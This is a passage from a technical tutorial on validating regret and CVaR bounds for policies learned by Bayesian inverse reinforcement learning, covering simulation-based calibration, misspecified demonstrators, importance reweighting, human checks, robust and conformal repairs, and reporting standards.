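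The new bound replaces the old one even if it is worse. If the engineer then changes the policy because of the new bound, she has used the second set of samples for selection too and needs a third. Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*, apply the same rule when choosing between several approximate posteriors. They pick the one that gives the smallest regions on one simulated data set and recalibrate it on another of equal size. Using fresh samples does not correct a wrong posterior.

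### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests the whole calculation on cases where the engineer knows the true reward function because she drew it herself. Each trial has four steps:

1. Draw a true reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations with the assumed demonstrator model.
3. Run the complete procedure on these demonstrations, including the learning of the policy and the calculation of the bound.
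4. Check whether the policy's regret under the true reward function is within the bound.

Suppose a 95% bound fails in 14 of 200 trials. Observed coverage is 186/200 = 93%, with a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07/200), or 1.8 percentage points. The result looks acceptable because the exact 95% confidence interval, 88.5% to 96.1%, includes 95%, and a procedure with a true coverage of 95% would fail at least 14 times in 13% of such tests.

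If the bound is the 479th lowest of 495 independent regrets, a correct procedure has a coverage of 479/496 = 96.6%, so the result should be compared with that figure instead of 95%. A correct procedure should fail about 7 times in 200 and would fail 14 or more times in only about 1% of such tests, so 14 failures probably mean there is an error in the sampler or the code.

Measuring coverage to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 trials, each with its own run of the sampler. At the speeds given earlier for a 12 × 12 grid, 200 trials with 299 effective samples each would take about 13 hours with ValueWalk and 170 days with PolicyWalk.

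The engineer can learn more from the same trials by recording the position of the true regret among the sorted sample regrets. Talts and colleagues plot these positions as a histogram with about 20 trials per bar, or ten bars for 200 trials. A correct procedure gives bars of equal height, apart from chance variation. A U shape means the samples are spread too narrowly, a hump means they are spread too widely, and a slope indicates bias. Spikes at the two ends are typical of correlated samples. The true regret may tie with some of the samples, as often happens at zero. Modrák and colleagues then pick its position at random from the tied positions, because otherwise even a correct procedure would give an uneven histogram.

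Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 gridworld comparison was a test of this kind, because the rewards and the demonstrations came from the assumed model. Besides the intervals for rewards, they examined 90% intervals for the expert's action probabilities. Coverage was 91.0% for ValueWalk, 91.3% for QVIRL and only 72.7% for AVRIL.

*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a program which ignores the data and returns the prior is perfectly calibrated on average, so it can pass a calibration check. For a policy fixed in advance, the program's bound would hold in 95% of trials even though the program ignored the demonstrations. Modrák and colleagues therefore also rank the likelihood of the data. When a program ignores the demonstrations, they are usually much more likely under the true reward function than under the program's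 samples, so the true reward function ranks near the top in most trials.

Opposite errors in different parts of the prior can also cancel. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt et al., 2025) concentrates the test on the region that matters for the data at hand. The engineer draws the "true" reward functions from the posterior given the real demonstrations, simulates additional demonstrations for each, and infers the reward again from the real and simulated demonstrations together. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, the posterior version found a problem that the ordinary test missed even with many trials. The posterior version is better for someone with one robot and one demonstrator, while the ordinary test suits a developer whose software has to work for many robots and demonstrators.

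### Demonstrators who break the model

Both versions generate and interpret the demonstrations under the same assumptions, so they cannot show what happens when those assumptions are wrong. To test that, the engineer changes the simulated demonstrator but not the learner.

The earlier example with two routes at each junction shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the policy always takes the route that the demonstrator chose less often. If the demonstrator is softmax with the assumed β, the exact bound at 0.95 holds in at least 95% of trials, whatever the value of β. Now suppose the demonstrator instead chooses wrongly 10% of the time, however large the difference between the routes. The table shows trials with 2 wrong choices out of 20.

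| Assumed β | Bound on regret | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 50 | 0.08 | 8% |

The mistakes give no information about the size of the difference, so under the uniform prior it is still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bound of 0.39 then holds in 39% of these trials. An engineer who ran only the matched test would have found nothing wrong with β = 50.

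Useful variations include demonstrators who repeat the same mistake, plan only a few steps ahead, or care about a feature missing from the learner's list. The engineer can then choose the settings with the best coverage under the least favourable plausible demonstrator. This check covers only the deviations she has thought of, and a failure may be hard to repair. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tested several methods that correct a wrong simulator using cases whose true parameters are known. With 1,000 such cases, the ranks became nearly even in a Gaussian problem, but in a wind-tunnel task they remained uneven for every method.

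### Reweighting approximate samples

If the reward samples come from an approximation Q with a known density, the engineer can reweight them towards the exact posterior. The importance ratio of a sample R is

r(R) = P(D | R) × P(R) / Q(R)

The posterior's unknown constant cancels when she divides each ratio by the sum of all the ratios. To find the VaR of return at 0.95, she sorts the samples from lowest to highest return and adds their weights until the total exceeds 5%. In the earlier example, where a disaster had a probability of 5% under the posterior but 3% under Q, the disastrous samples get a ratio of 1.67 and the others 0.98, which restores the correct CVaR. When the data are demonstrations, calculating the ratios requires planning once per sample, which is far less work than the 10,000 steps of a Markov chain.

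Reweighting fails if a few samples have enormous ratios, because the result then depends almost entirely on them. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest ratios (the top 67 for 495 samples) and replaces them with smoother values from the fitted curve. The estimated shape parameter, k̂, shows how heavy the tail is. If k̂ is above 0.5, the ratios have infinite variance, and if it is above 0.7, the estimates are too unreliable to use. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives a stricter limit on k̂ for small samples, 1 − 1/log₁₀ N, where N is the number of samples. This limit is 0.63 for 495 samples and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200.

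Researchers disagree about what a low k̂ proves. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) takes a k̂ below 0.5 to mean that the approximation is close enough to the posterior. Huggins and colleagues use k̂ only to decide whether reweighting will work, because in one of their examples an approximation with k̂ = 0.40 was less accurate than another with 0.55.

A Gaussian example supports the narrower reading. Suppose a policy's return depends on one uncertain weight, and Q has the correct mean but r times the correct standard deviation, where r < 1. The true value of k is then 1 − r². When r = 0.75, k is 0.44, which passes the check, but an unweighted 95% bound from Q holds with only 89% probability. The engineer should therefore report the reweighted bound rather than the original one when the check passes.

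A low k̂ is also not evidence that Q covers the whole posterior. If the sampler in the two-plan example misses sample 1, the other 19 samples all have the same ratio and the diagnostic looks perfect. Ensembles and dropout have no density Q(R), so they can't be checked this way.

### Held-out human judgements

The first five checks are computational. The last compares the results with human judgements that the learner has not seen, the simplest of which are withheld preferences. If the reward samples give an 80% probability that people prefer one behaviour to another, people should choose it about 80% of the time. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) made this comparison for five methods, grouping the predictions into ten bins, and found the lowest calibration error for PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC.

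Withheld demonstrations can reveal overconfidence that a policy's score does not show. In the Atari game Pong, Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL scored 19.7 points, behavioural cloning 19.1 and IQ-Learn, a method that learns a single set of Q-values, 20.0. But the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in withheld demonstrations was −2.1 for QVIRL, −14.8 for behavioural cloning and −12.4 for IQ-Learn. The comparison somewhat favours QVIRL because its likelihood formula accounts for its uncertainty.

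The policy may reach situations that no demonstrator reached, so people should also judge recordings of the policy itself. If none of 59 randomly chosen runs gets a bad rating, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all runs would get one. Only this check can reveal that a feature such as the patient's pain is missing from the reward model altogether. It can easily miss rare disasters, since one that happens in 1 of 1,000 runs has a 94% chance of not appearing in 59. It also depends on whether the raters want what the owner wants and can see the harm in a recording.

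### Repairs and their assumptions

Computing the bound at a higher α is the easiest fix. It assumes that the samples extend far enough into the true tail but too few of them fall there, or that their spread is too small by a known factor. It doesn't help if a cluster or a feature is missing.

A distributionally robust bound replaces the CVaR under the fitted posterior with the lowest CVaR under any distribution within a chosen distance of it. According to *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), how much a small total variation distance lowers the bound depends on the gap between VaR and the worst possible outcome. At α = 0.95 and with smoothly distributed returns, each 0.01 of distance lowers the robust CVaR by a fifth of this gap, which is 6.8 points if VaR is 4 and the lowest possible return is −30. The worst case has no simple form for other distance measures,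 but *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) reduces it to a search over three numbers.

The added assumption is that the correct posterior lies within the chosen distance of Q, which nobody can check directly. The type of distance also matters, because many divergences only let the adversary change the probabilities of reward functions that Q already includes. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the effect of such changes disappears as the posterior narrows, whereas sensitivity to a wrong likelihood remains. In the junction example with β = 50, the posterior after 200 choices lies close to a difference of 0.04, so a modest change in its probabilities would not raise the bound to the true 0.3. A Wasserstein distance also lets the adversary change the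 rewards themselves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this distance for language models and shows that the set of possible reward distributions then reduces to a set of possible mean rewards for each prompt.

Conformal calibration uses cases whose outcome is known to set the size of the correction. The engineer subtracts the bound from the true regret in each of n such cases and sorts the differences from lowest to highest. She then adds the difference at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, to every future bound. For the 200 trials above, this is the 191st difference, or the tenth highest, which is positive because 14 bounds were too low. The corrected bound covers at least 95% of new cases on average, provided that they are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of old and new cases is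 equally likely. At α = 0.95, the engineer needs at least 19 known cases.

Patel and colleagues use simulated cases, which are easy to generate but correct only errors in the computation. Correcting for the behaviour of real demonstrators requires people whose reward functions are known, such as participants who are assigned rewards and then demonstrate a task. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) avoids this requirement by calibrating on held-out decisions. The resulting set has a specified probability of containing parameters that explain the next decision, but those parameters may not be the true ones, so the guarantee does not bound regret.

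Known outcomes are easier to collect for language models, because people can rate the responses. In Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, a model writes several responses to each prompt and keeps those that an automatic toxicity score places below a threshold. People rate the responses to a sample of prompts. The method then sets the highest threshold that keeps an upper confidence limit on the CVaR of the worst retained ratings below a target. If no response passes, the model declines to answer. The method allows the automatic score to be arbitrarily wrong, but it requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the rated ones, and its main guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of prompts. The CVaR is taken over prompts and responses rather than over reward functions.

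Such guarantees hold only on average, so they can fail for a particular kind of prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proves coverage for each prompt separately, but only as the amount of calibration data grows without limit. The proof also assumes that the model learns the distribution of rewards correctly and that this distribution has a single peak.

Collecting more demonstrations helps if they concern the rewards that are still uncertain and the demonstrator model is roughly right. If the model is badly wrong, the posterior narrows around a wrong answer. The remaining option is to keep a trusted baseline and deploy the learned policy only if a lower bound on its margin over the baseline is positive. With the detour as the baseline, the shortcut's VaR of −2 would rule it out. This assumes that experience, rather than the same doubtful posterior, has shown the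 baseline to be safe, and that it will stay safe in the new environment.

### What to disclose

A report of a bound should state:

- the performance figure, its units and the rule that fixes the scale of the rewards
- the risk level α, the sampling confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples and their effective number in the tail
- the prior, the features, the discount factor, and the demonstrator model with its β
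- the number of demonstrations and who gave them
- whether the reward samples come from MCMC or an approximation, with R̂ or k̂ where available
- whether the engineer fixed the policy before drawing the samples for the bound
- coverage in simulated trials, with the number of trials, for demonstrators who fit the model and for those who do not
- the results of tests with people, and the situations that these tests left out
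- any repair to the bound and the assumption it adds
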